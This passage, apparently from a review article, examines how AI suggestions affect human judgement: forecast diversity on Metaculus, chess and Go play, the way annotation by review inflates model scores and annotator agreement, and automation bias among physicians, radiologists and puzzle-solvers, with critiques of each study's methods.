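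This fits the theory, but the evidence is thin. The researchers decided to drop the Bitcoin question after seeing the results, which left only five questions. They say they are largely agnostic about the effect on combined forecasts. They also did not report the spread of the forecasts, and a change in the median's accuracy does not by itself show that the forecasts became more alike. Every participant had a chatbot of some kind, so the trial cannot compare assisted forecasters with unassisted ones.

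### Three models and a crowd

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for the same effect outside the laboratory, on Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. Spiro first examined how similar the models' mistakes are to one another, and then whether those mistakes had spread to the human forecasters.

For the first part, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave probabilities for 568 yes/no questions that were already settled. Spiro calculated each error as the forecast minus the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, so a 70% forecast has an error of −0.3 if the event happens and +0.7 if it doesn't. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. Because the models might have learned some outcomes in training, Spiro repeated the calculation without the 154 questions on which all three had been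 extremely confident and correct, and the average was 0.78.

Three forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, according to the formula for the effective number of judges. Spiro describes the three models as "a single oracle with noise" and contrasts their correlation with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical among human forecasters.

That contrast is misleading because each model's error is its answer minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for both. This alone makes their errors rise and fall together. In the extreme case, two people who answer close to 50% on every question will have almost perfectly correlated errors, about −0.5 whenever the event happens and +0.5 whenever it doesn't, even if the small differences between their answers are random.

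A more realistic case gives almost exactly Spiro's figure. Suppose that half the events happen, and that two forecasters give an average of 63% to events that happen and 37% to events that don't. Around those averages their forecasts vary independently, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Their typical error is then 0.37 in one direction or the other, depending on the outcome. The outcome contributes 0.37² ≈ 0.137 to the variance of each person's errors, and this part is common to both. The independent variation contributes 0.2² = 0.04. So:

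*correlation of errors = 0.137 / (0.137 + 0.04) ≈ 0.77*

These two forecasters are both unsure, and their forecasts are scored against the same outcomes, but they share no mistaken beliefs. Their average squared error would be about 0.18, close to the 0.16 to 0.18 that Spiro reports for the three models.

The example does not prove that the models' mistakes were independent. All three overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, so they shared a bias. The multiple-choice results of Kim and colleagues also point to shared mistakes, and their measure does not have this problem. But we cannot tell from the 0.77 how much of the similarity comes from the models. A better test would correlate the models' forecasts separately for events that happened and events that didn't, and do the same for human forecasters on the same questions. The human range that Spiro cites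 comes from earlier research, not from Metaculus. The three models are also old, so even a corrected figure would be weak evidence about current ones.

For the second part, Spiro used 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Metaculus's community forecast is a median of its users' forecasts that gives more weight to recent ones. Spiro compared the last community forecast before November 2022 with the first one after the start of February 2023, and found that the forecasts had moved towards the models' answers, with a correlation of 0.20. ChatGPT may not have caused this, because forecasts usually improve as news arrives, which would also move them towards the models' answers where those were right.

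Spiro therefore estimated both influences together in a regression:

*shift in the crowd = constant + β₁ × (outcome − old forecast) + β₂ × (model's forecast − old forecast)*

The coefficient for the truth, β₁, was 0.061 and clearly different from zero. The coefficient for the models, β₂, was 0.023 (p = 0.36). If the models were 10 percentage points above the crowd, the crowd moved up by an estimated 0.23 points beyond its movement towards the truth, which is not statistically distinguishable from no extra movement.

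The results also cannot rule out a real effect. If the true coefficient were 0.023, a study of this size would detect it only 23% of the time, and Spiro estimates that a reliable test would need about 500 questions. An effect is also harder to detect because Spiro collected the models' forecasts in 2025, whereas Metaculus users in early 2023 could have consulted only the chatbots of that time, which may have given different answers. Metaculus users were also much more accurate than the models, with an average squared error of 0.08, so they had little reason to defer to the models.

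Spiro also found no change in the variance of the community forecasts. This variance measures how much the combined forecast differs from question to question, so it doesn't show whether the people answering any one question had come to agree more.

Finally, Spiro compared the average biases of the models and the crowd in five subject areas, such as technology and health. Before ChatGPT the two patterns were similar, with a correlation of 0.87, but afterwards the correlation was −0.28. Spiro suggests that the models learned biases people already had. This is plausible, since models learn from human writing. But with only five data points, some based on fewer than ten questions, chance could easily have produced the change.

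### Chess and Go

Chess and Go players have had superhuman programs for years, and websites and archives have kept records of the players' moves. These programs are not language models, and the players studied learned from them between games instead of consulting them during play. The records are still useful because they cover real decisions over long periods, but they give mixed evidence on whether assistance narrows the range of human judgements.

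Riedl and Bogert (2024), in *Who Benefits from AI?*, studied about 52,000 players on Lichess, a free chess website where players can have a finished game analysed by Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human. Groups of players who had used the analysis more played a less varied set of openings, the first moves of a game. Since keen players may both use the analysis more and specialise more, Riedl and Bogert also compared the diversity of openings in the 15 days before and after each of 42 updates to the website between 2020 and 2023.

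After the 24 updates that concerned the analysis feature, diversity fell by 0.14 standard deviations, or by 0.27 with 30-day windows. After the 18 other updates, it rose by 0.19, or by 0.17 with 30-day windows. It did not change around randomly chosen dates. The comparison with other updates makes this stronger evidence than a simple trend. But the researchers counted an update as related to AI if its release notes contained the word "analysis", and they could not observe whether each update led people to use the feature more. It is also unclear why the other updates would have raised diversity, though Riedl and Bogert suggest that they improved the site's puzzles and lessons.

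The loss of variety did not come with better play. Players who asked for analysis after losing seemed to improve, but this benefit disappeared once the researchers adjusted for signs of motivation.

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. The researchers measured a game's novelty by how early its sequence of moves differed from that of every earlier game in their records. Novelty had been declining for decades, as one would expect when the stock of past games keeps growing, but it rose sharply after the program AlphaGo beat a world champion in March 2016 and other superhuman programs followed over the next year.

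Novel moves also became better. Shin and colleagues used another program to estimate each move's effect on the chance of winning, and found that novel moves had previously been about 0.6 percentage points worse than other moves. Afterwards they were only about 0.1 points worse, even though other moves had improved too. Copying cannot explain all of this improvement, because moves that differed from the program's choice also got better.

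The study measures novelty by comparing each game with past games, so it doesn't directly measure decision diversity, which is how much people differ when they face the same position today. The two are related, because if everyone had copied one new opening exactly, only the first such game would have counted as novel at that point. But players could all adopt the same new style with small variations, and each game would count as novel while the players became more alike. The study also compares two periods without a comparison group of professionals who lacked access to the programs.

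The chess and Go results may therefore both be right. Professionals learned from AlphaGo that some long-accepted moves were mistakes, which gave them reasons to experiment. Lichess players got more feedback from a kind of program that had been stronger than any human for well over a decade. A model could introduce unfamiliar options when it first appears, then make people's judgements more alike once they have all learned which options it rates highly. Neither study followed the same players through both stages, however.

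### Where narrowing is established

The evidence for narrowing is strongest for short creative texts when the model supplies the ideas. Two randomised experiments, with different tasks and models, found that such help made people's work more alike. Both used embeddings to measure similarity, and neither involved long projects or professional writers. When the model only refines people's ideas, the ideas seem to stay distinct while the explanations become more alike, but only one experiment has shown this.

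When the same generic agent chooses for everyone, choices move towards popular options. When people chose for themselves from a list ordered by a model, the range of their choices narrowed almost not at all. None of these studies tested the case in between, where a model recommends one option and a person decides. The chess data suggest that repeated feedback from a single source can narrow what people do even when they make every move themselves, though the effect was small.

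Narrowing is mostly untested for judgements with a right answer. None of the forecasting or analysis studies compared how widely people's answers varied with and without a language model. Anchoring might cause some narrowing, but the Metaculus data are too weak to confirm it or rule it out. The trial of forecasting assistants suggests that the direction of the model's errors may matter more to the group than the loss of diversity. Labelling is easier to study because several annotators can judge the same item with and without a suggestion, and researchers can count how often they agree.

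## What happens to data when annotators review a model's suggestions?

Annotation means labelling texts, images or records so that people can count them or use them to train and test a model. Because people disagree, a project often has several annotators label each item and keeps a label only if a majority choose it. The resulting labels are then treated as "ground truth", the correct answers against which models are scored.

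A common score is F1. Suppose that annotators put the label "Safety" on 10 complaints out of 100 by majority vote, and a model puts it on 12, of which 6 are among the annotators' 10. The model's precision, the share of its labels that the key confirms, is 6 out of 12, or 50%. Its recall, the share of the key's labels that it finds, is 6 out of 10, or 60%. F1 combines the two and simplifies to:

*F1 = 2 × labels in both / (labels from the model + labels in the key)*

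Here it is 12 / 22, or about 0.55, where 1 would be a perfect match.

Now suppose the annotators review the model's 12 suggestions instead of starting from nothing. They accept four labels that they would not have chosen on their own, and they overlook two of the four safety complaints that the model missed. The key now has 12 labels, 10 of them shared with the model, and F1 rises to 20 / 24, or 0.83, even though the model's output is the same.

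### Two hundred excerpts about the pandemic

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured this effect using 200 excerpts from group conversations about COVID-19 and vaccination, held in New York in 2022. Community workers had written a codebook that defined 20 themes for these conversations. The theme "Employers", for example, covered people whose workplace influenced their health decisions. Five crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, labelled each excerpt with any themes that applied.

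A control group saw no suggestions, and three other groups saw GPT-4's labels in different displays. The first display listed them under the excerpt as "Suggested tags". The second was the same but disclosed that the tags came from AI. The third highlighted the suggested labels in the answer form. The researchers also repeated the plain list with a different model, Llama 3.1, and with 200 excerpts from conversations in Boston. In total, 410 people made more than 7,000 annotations, and each person worked in one condition.

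The table shows the share of GPT-4's labels that the annotators also gave, depending on how many of the five had to agree. The ranges cover the three displays.

| Annotators who gave the label | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least four of five | 24% | 56–65% |
| All five | 8% | 28–38% |

Most annotators rejected or overlooked more than half of GPT-4's labels when they worked without suggestions, but accepted more than four in five when the labels were suggested to them. Telling them that the labels came from AI did not prevent this. Full consensus was highest, at 38%, when the form highlighted the labels in advance. The reported significance test compares that figure with the control group's 8%, so the evidence that suggestions increase consensus is much stronger than the evidence that highlighting labels is more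 persuasive than listing them.

The suggestions did not save time, which is the usual reason for this design. Annotators spent an average of 54 seconds on an excerpt without them and 66 to 79 seconds with them, though the comparison isn't quite fair because the assisted groups also had to rate the suggestions. Annotators with suggestions did report more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the community's concerns.

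Annotators' performance on test questions did not detectably change, and the failure rate across all conditions was 11.6%. Schroeder and colleagues chose these questions because nearly everyone in an earlier exercise had agreed on the answers. The questions could therefore identify an annotator who had misunderstood the task, but not one who deferred to the model on difficult excerpts.

Reviewing a model's suggestions is sometimes faster than labelling without them. In *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that experts extracting details of events from news adopted 60% of a model's suggestions and took 25% less time. *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) reports a small check on emotion labels with two annotators. Labelling without the model's answers took about 50% longer and only slightly lowered agreement, so the team went back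 to reviewing. Reviewing may save time on some tasks but not others because an annotator can quickly check a suggested date or place against an article, but must still read and think about a whole conversation to decide which of 20 themes fit it.

### A better score for the same model

Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 against the majority labels of unaided annotators and found an average F1 of 0.47 across the 20 themes. Against labels from annotators who had seen GPT-4's list, its average was 0.79. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. The scores rose because the annotators' labels had shifted towards each model's answers, not because either model had improved.

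The increase varied by theme. GPT-4's score rose from 0.28 to 0.82 for trust in community organisations, but it was 0.81 with either answer key for discussion of life after the pandemic. An organisation that tested the model against reviewed labels would therefore get the most misleading scores on some of the themes where the model and unaided people disagreed most, which it would most need to examine.

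The labels also changed what a reader would conclude about New Yorkers. One theme covered people who based their health decisions on data. Unaided annotators found it in 4 excerpts, making it the rarest of the three personal motivations in the codebook. Annotators who saw GPT-4's list found it in 19, tying it for second. A health department planning a vaccination campaign might reasonably respond to the higher count by publishing more statistics.

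An appendix lists only 12 excerpts that GPT-4 had labeled with this theme. If that count is right, annotators copying GPT-4's labels cannot explain the whole increase. Seeing the label on some excerpts may have prompted annotators to look for the theme in others, but the experiment did not test this. Such labels can also become training data for later models, which is one of several ways errors spread.

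The same inflation occurred well before language models became common annotation tools. Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, studied parsers, programs that mark how the words in a sentence depend on one another. Five trained students worked on 360 sentences. For each sentence, one student wrote an analysis from scratch and a second corrected it. A third corrected the output of one parser, Turbo, and a fourth corrected the output of another, RBG. The researchers scored both parsers against each of the three resulting answer keys. A parser's score was the percentage of words for which both the connection and its type matched the key.

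| What the students corrected to make the key | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Another student's analysis | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| Turbo's output | 89.2 | 84.9 |
| RBG's output | 84.4 | 87.9 |

The parsers scored equally well against the human key, but each beat the other by three to four points when the key was its own corrected output. A clinic comparing two suppliers' models could likewise wrongly favour one if its staff had produced the test labels by reviewing that model's suggestions. Each parser also scored higher on the other's key than on the human one, presumably because the parsers shared habits that the students did not have. Using a different model from the one being tested to suggest the labels would therefore reduce the inflation in its score but not remove it.

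These students had months of experience and had to mark explicitly that they approved each line, so the effect isn't confined to hurried crowdworkers.

### Why agreement stops being evidence

Projects usually judge the quality of their labels by how often annotators agree. Raw agreement can mislead, because two people who put "not urgent" on nearly everything will agree most of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

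*κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)*

The agreement score is 0 when two people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. According to *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), researchers often call values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and treat anything above 0.67 as good enough to draw conclusions from.

Agreement is useful evidence when annotators work separately, because the text and the codebook are then the most likely reasons they chose the same label. A shared suggestion gives them another reason to agree. Suppose two annotators label complaints as urgent or not urgent without reading them. Each accepts the model's suggestion 85% of the time and tosses a coin otherwise. If the model suggests each answer equally often, they will agree on about 86% of complaints. Chance agreement is 50%, so κ is (0.86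 − 0.5) / 0.5, or about 0.72.

Two annotators who label complaints without reading them can reach a kappa of 0.72, which passes the usual threshold, if both copy from the same model's suggestions. Their kappa would be 0.72 even if the suggestions were random. Kappa's correction for chance depends only on how often each person uses each label, so it doesn't account for both people copying from the same source. Unless there is separate evidence that the suggestions were good, high agreement after annotators review them doesn't show that the labels are reliable.

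Real annotators do read, so the inflation in agreement will usually be smaller. Berzak and colleagues cite a 1993 study in which annotators labelling parts of speech agreed on 92.8% of words when working from scratch and 96.5% when correcting a program's output. In some projects the inflation may be negligible. For *Digital Registrar*, two pathologists extracted details from cancer reports by editing a language model's draft, then redid 196 cases without the draft. Kappa changed by only 0.015 on average and not at all in 72 of 93 comparisons. The pathologists may have remembered some cases, but a small change is also to be expected when specialists copy definite facts from a report, because the report itself keeps their answers similar. The inflation should be largest where the text is more open to interpretation, as in the New York conversations.

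### Perhaps the model was right

The assisted labels in New York were not necessarily worse. Schroeder and colleagues compared GPT-4 with a majority of crowdworkers, who had only low to medium agreement with one another before anyone saw a suggestion. Perhaps people really did mention data in 19 excerpts, and the unaided annotators, with 20 themes to consider, missed most of those excerpts. In that case, the higher F1 would be closer to the truth than the lower one.

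Models sometimes label data more accurately than people do. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) summarises earlier comparisons in which ChatGPT-3.5 outperformed crowdworkers but not trained annotators, and GPT-4 outperformed both. While building *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a dataset of remarks that reveal something about the speaker, researchers found that a model had correctly labelled several examples that human annotators had overlooked.

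A low score against human labels may also reflect the task more than the model. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated 14 annotation studies with language models and measured agreement using Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does. Models agreed less with people on the tasks where people agreed less with one another. In the seven studies where people agreed more, alpha averaged 0.61 between people and, excluding the oldest model, ranged from 0.47 to 0.64 between people and models. In the other seven, that average was 0.28 and that range was 0.29 to 0.44.

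Agreement between two models does not show that their labels are correct. GPT-4 and Llama matched each other (average F1 of 0.62) better than either matched the unaided crowd, but they may both have applied the codebook correctly or both misread it in the same way. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have understood some themes, such as "Health Education & Support", differently from the crowd.

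A better test would take the excerpts where the unaided and assisted majorities differ and give both sets of labels to independent judges, in random order and without saying where each came from. The community workers who wrote the codebook would be good candidates. If the judges preferred most of the assisted labels, the suggestions improved the data, but if they preferred the unaided ones, the annotators accepted mistakes. If the judges split on an excerpt, it may support more than one reading, and the dataset should record that rather than a single answer.

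In a test of this kind by Berzak and colleagues, the one student who had not yet worked on a sentence ranked its competing analyses without knowing their sources. Where the key based on Turbo's output differed from the human key, these judges preferred the human version about 62% to 64% of the time, depending on the kind of label. They preferred it 74% to 85% of the time where a reviewer had approved an answer that only one of the parsers gave, and 52% to 58% of the time where both parsers had given the same answer. Reviewers had therefore missed real mistakes, mostly ones that only one parser made. Agreement between today's language models may be a weaker sign of correctness than it was for those parsers, because models often choose the same wrong answer.

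The judges also need to see some items on which everyone agrees. *Large language models can extract metadata for annotation of human neuroimaging publications* compared a model's answers with those of graduate students and of a human process with several rounds of review. The model was 95.6% accurate, slightly better than the students at 94.2%. After checking every mismatch and finding some human errors, the researchers raised the model's figure to 97.7% and put the full human process at 99.6%. Checking mismatches cannot reveal a mistake that the people and the model both made, so all these figures could be somewhat too high.

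### When people correct a wrong suggestion

The greenhouse-gas experiment by Beck and colleagues has known right answers because experts had already extracted the figures from the company reports. Each participant checked ten tables, but the researchers scored only the last seven, in which four suggestions were wrong and three were right.

How often participants caught a mistake depended heavily on its type. They caught 82% of figures with a slip such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or the wrong emissions category in the same table. When spotting the mistake required applying the definitions in the instructions, they caught only 31%, even though the definitions were on every screen. One correct suggestion also depended on a technical distinction between two ways of accounting for purchased electricity, and only 21% of participants accepted it.

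A review step may therefore remove typing errors but leave mistakes of interpretation in the data. These mistakes are harder to find later because the wrong figure is a real number from the report and looks plausible. Tracking time on the screen would not have helped to find them either, since participants spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong suggestions and 55 on right ones. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference, perhaps because it was small or because lack of effort wasn't the problem.

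Having to type the right figure discouraged people from rejecting suggestions, so Beck and colleagues propose that one group only judge whether each suggestion is correct and another supply the replacements. Rejecting a suggestion would then take a reviewer no more effort than accepting it. They didn't test this arrangement in the experiment, and it would need a second set of staff.

Sceptics of AI rejected more suggestions and were more accurate, but this finding needs more caution. It covers only the 1,230 of the 2,784 participants who had answered six questions about AI and automation a week before the task. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. However, they did not assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may differ from other participants in other ways, such as how well they read tables.

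Scepticism also had an unusual advantage here, because more than half of the scored suggestions were wrong. Suppose a sceptical reviewer catches 75% of wrong suggestions but also rejects 25% of right ones, while a trusting reviewer catches 60% and rejects 15%. If four in seven suggestions are wrong, the sceptic judges 75% of them correctly and the trusting reviewer about 71%. If only one in twenty is wrong, the sceptic judges 75% correctly and the trusting reviewer about 84%. Choosing reviewers for their distrust of AI would therefore be a poor general rule, although the sceptic lets fewer of the model's errors through in both cases, which may matter more than overall accuracy when errors do serious harm.

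Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so their experiment cannot show whether the suggestions improved or damaged the data. Schroeder and colleagues had such a group but no independent answer key. A stronger experiment would have both.

### Marking what matters before the model helps

In a different design, people set the criteria and the model applies them. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, 2026) describes a prototype for judging AI systems' answers to questions. A person lists "nuggets", which are pieces of information that a good answer should contain or avoid. In a common alternative, the person corrects the score that a model proposes for each answer.

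In one of Dietz's examples, about the growing demand for avocados, an expert reads several systems' answers, highlights a sentence about criminal groups in Mexico's avocado industry and types a short note on why it matters. Only then does the model rewrite the note as a standard question, which the expert can edit. Here the question is how rising demand has contributed to crime in Mexico. The expert also marks the nugget as something an answer must have, should have or should avoid.

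Before settling on a nugget's wording, the expert can see which passages the model would match to it, each graded from 1 to 5. The model will miss relevant passages if the wording is too narrow and accept nearly every answer if it is too broad. The model then checks all the answers against all the nuggets, and the expert inspects the resulting ranking of systems. Because each score is tied to particular nuggets and quotations, a colleague who disagrees with a score can see whether the expert chose the wrong criterion or the model matched it badly.

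Ordinary labelling could use the same first step. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a study of evaluative language, recommends that annotators mark the exact expression behind each label, because the researchers could not tell what their annotators had focused on. In the complaints office, a reviewer would highlight the words about somebody else's tablets before the software suggested any category. If the software then suggested "Institutional processes", the reviewer would see that suggestion next to the evidence that contradicts it.

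In Dietz's design, the expert finds nuggets by reading AI-written answers, so they may not think of an important fact that all of those answers leave out. Dietz recognises that reading the answers can introduce bias and recommends hiding the systems' names and shuffling the order. This prevents favouritism towards a particular system but doesn't help the expert notice a missing fact. Asking the expert to list some nuggets before reading any answers might help. The model also has some influence in the later steps, since the expert may accept a rewritten question whose meaning has subtly changed, or adjust a nugget until the model's matches look right.

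Nobody has yet shown that the prototype works better than the alternatives. Dietz describes the tool and the reasoning behind it but reports no user trial and no comparison with experts who correct a model's scores or score answers without help. Such a comparison would need to measure how many important facts each group missed, how well its rankings matched those of independent experts, and how long each method took.

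## How often do people catch a model's mistake?

An acceptance rate doesn't show how many of the model's mistakes a reviewer caught. Suppose a reviewer in the complaints office accepts 95 of the model's 100 labels. The reviewer may have changed the only five that were wrong, or changed five at random and probably missed most of the mistakes. A manager can't tell which happened without knowing which labels were wrong.

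To measure how often people catch a model's mistakes, experimenters deliberately place errors, called seeded errors, in its output. They calculate the catch rate, which is the share of wrong suggestions that people reject, and compare it with how often the same people accept right ones. A reviewer who accepts 90% of right suggestions and 20% of wrong ones is using the advice well, but a reviewer who accepts 90% of both is not telling them apart. Beck and colleagues used this method in their greenhouse-gas experiment.

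Researchers also have to decide what counts as a catch. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of trainee radiologists, counted an answer as automation bias if it matched the AI's wrong suggestion. By that definition, a reviewer who rejects the wrong label "Institutional processes" but chooses "Listening" when the answer is "Safety" has avoided automation bias but still answered wrongly. Most of the trials below report how often people's final answers were right, which can be lower than the rate at which they rejected bad advice.

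The choice of comparison group matters even more. Comparing people who got correct advice with people who got wrong advice shows how much their answers depend on the advice. To show whether wrong advice left people worse off than they would have been alone, a trial also needs a group that got no advice, and few trials have all three groups.

### Physicians who had trained for it

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to judge their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half could consult GPT-4o's original recommendations, and the other half could consult versions with deliberate errors in three of the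 cases. Consulting the recommendations was optional, and all the physicians could also use conventional resources. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the model.

Three physicians who didn't know which group an answer came from scored the diagnostic reasoning on the range of diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Physicians given error-free advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those given flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10.0 to 26.6).

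These averages understate the effect of the errors, because they include the three cases without any. If both groups did equally well on those three, the flawed-advice group put the right diagnosis first in only about 62% of the cases with errors. That is a large drop from 90.5%, but physicians still put the right diagnosis first more often than not despite the wrong advice. Some of those who did had presumably not opened the advice.

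Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, that the trial had no untrained physicians for comparison, so it can't show that training doesn't work. The course may have helped physicians even though it didn't fully protect them from flawed advice. The trial also had no group without AI, so it doesn't show that flawed advice was worse than none. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial with 72 trained physicians, tested a possible remedy.

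### Radiologists and a system that did not exist

Earlier evidence comes from a simulated AI system for reading mammograms. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. They saw a suggested rating for each image and believed that it came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

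Sánchez reports that the least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for the most experienced. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to give the correct rating, but they still got more than half of these cases wrong.

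When the suggestions were right, the three groups were almost equally accurate. A hospital that tested its staff with a reliable system would therefore see hardly any difference between novices and veterans, because the difference appears only when the system is wrong, which may be rare.

Dratsch and colleagues compared right suggestions with wrong ones and had no baseline without suggestions, so part of the fall in accuracy may reflect how much the right suggestions helped. Another experiment that Sánchez reviews did have such a baseline. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The extra misses were omission errors, like the unflagged complaint about the tablets. The sample was small,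 and the researchers had put many AI errors in the test set, but the comparison shows that the prompts made readers worse at finding these cancers than they were alone.

A colleague's confident but mistaken opinion can mislead a doctor as much as a model's can. Sánchez also cites an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI system or a human expert. However, one doctor's mistake reaches fewer colleagues than a widely used model's.

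### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) included all three conditions. Participants answered seven puzzles that invite a quick wrong answer. In a well-known example of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o in a chat window. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the assistant give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with access to the assistant got 71.0% right when it was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong.

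Participants opened the chat on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, meaning that a person adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves. They contrast it with using a calculator, where the person hands over one step and keeps control of the rest.

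The 79.8% overstates the harm the assistant did. Unaided people got more than half of these puzzles wrong, and the assistant's wrong answer was the intuitive one, so many who followed it would have given it anyway. A better measure is the fall in accuracy of about 14 points, from 45.8% without the assistant to 31.5% with access to it. If access made no difference when people left the chat closed, accuracy fell by about 27 points on puzzles where they opened it, which is still serious.

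The experiment also can't show how hard people thought. Some may have copied the answer at once, while others may have read the explanation carefully and found it convincing. Both would look like surrender in the data. The results do show that people didn't notice how unreliable the assistant was. Average confidence was 77.0% with access to the assistant and 65.3% without, and confidence did not fall significantly among those who had received more wrong answers.

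### An answer where people had none

A reviewer who isn't sure about a complaint can leave its label blank or pass it to a colleague. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) studied whether people still decline to answer when a model offers an answer. In five experiments, 3,132 participants were given six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could decline any of them.

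The researchers chose the model Step 3.5 Flash because it was almost always wrong on these questions. They wanted to see how people behave when an answer is available but bad. Some stronger models often answered five of the six questions correctly, so the results do not estimate how often AI misleads people about films.

When no money was at stake, people without AI declined to answer between 17% and 44% of the questions, depending on the experiment, compared with between 1% and 6% for people with AI. Access to the model reduced correct answers by about two-thirds, from 27.5% to 9.2%. Average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a scale from 0 to 100, in the one experiment that measured it. Results were similar in the last experiment, where the advice appeared automatically instead of on request.

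Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was nearly always wrong, following it can't count as sensible delegation to a reliable tool. Following it did turn out badly, but the decision may still have been sensible, because the participants did not know that the researchers had picked a model for its failures. Someone who has never seen *Momo*, and whose usual assistant gives good answers, has some reason to think that a specific reply is more likely to be right than a guess.

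In the experiments with payments, participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so answering was worthwhile whenever they thought they were more likely right than wrong. People with AI access reported an average confidence of 73.5. If that number roughly reflects the probability they had in mind, answering was reasonable given what they believed, but the belief was badly mistaken. Their mistake was trusting the AI's answer, and reminding them that they could say "I don't know" would not have corrected it.

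This matters for any workflow that relies on people to report their own doubts. If the complaints office sends a case to a second reader only when the first is unsure, a suggested label that makes the first reader feel sure will keep the cases that most need a second reading from getting one.

### Experts doing their own work

Some studies have found less evidence of automation bias among professionals. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, examined why experiments on AI advice disagree about this bias. Nine studies in their review found it and four did not. Five of the nine used crowdworkers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two tested people with relevant expertise on tasks outside their work. The other two used experts on realistic tasks and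 found much weaker evidence of the bias. All four studies that found no bias also used experts on tasks that fitted their jobs.

Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the bias in earlier studies could come from participants who had no reason to review the advice properly. The pattern fits this explanation, but it comes from a few studies that also differed in their systems, tasks and measures. The counts are also a little rough, since the groups within the nine add up to ten. The mammography experiment is an exception, because reading mammograms is part of a radiologist's job.

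A trial in two Chinese hospitals seems to offer stronger reassurance because it took place during real consultations. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 2,069 patients either to talk to a chatbot before seeing a specialist or to see the specialist directly. The chatbot took a medical history and wrote a report with possible diagnoses and suggested tests, which the specialist read before the consultation.

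Tao and colleagues trained a program to distinguish notes from assisted and unassisted consultations, to test whether physicians were adopting the chatbot's assessments. Its F1 score was 0.57, about what tossing a coin for each note would score, given that about two-thirds of the 876 notes came from assisted consultations. The number of diagnoses, tests and treatments also did not differ detectably between the two groups. They call this compelling evidence against direct adoption of the chatbot's content.

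That conclusion is too strong. The researchers displayed the report on the patient's phone so that physicians couldn't copy it into their notes, and physicians read it for an average of 15 seconds. If the chatbot usually suggested what a specialist would have concluded anyway, the notes wouldn't show whether physicians had followed it. If physicians occasionally adopted a wrong diagnosis, that would also be hard to detect across whole notes, many of which were incomplete. Of the 72 physicians who found the chatbot useful for decisions, 63 named its preliminary diagnoses among its most valuable features.

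The trial had no seeded errors, so it can't show how physicians respond to a wrong report or how often they catch the mistake. It does show that a model's report can shorten consultations, here by 29%, without visibly changing what physicians write.

### Why do the results differ?

The table lists the accuracy figures from the trials with wrong advice. For Qazi and colleagues, the last column covers all six cases, three of which had wrong advice. Marcoccia and colleagues used a model that was wrong almost every time.

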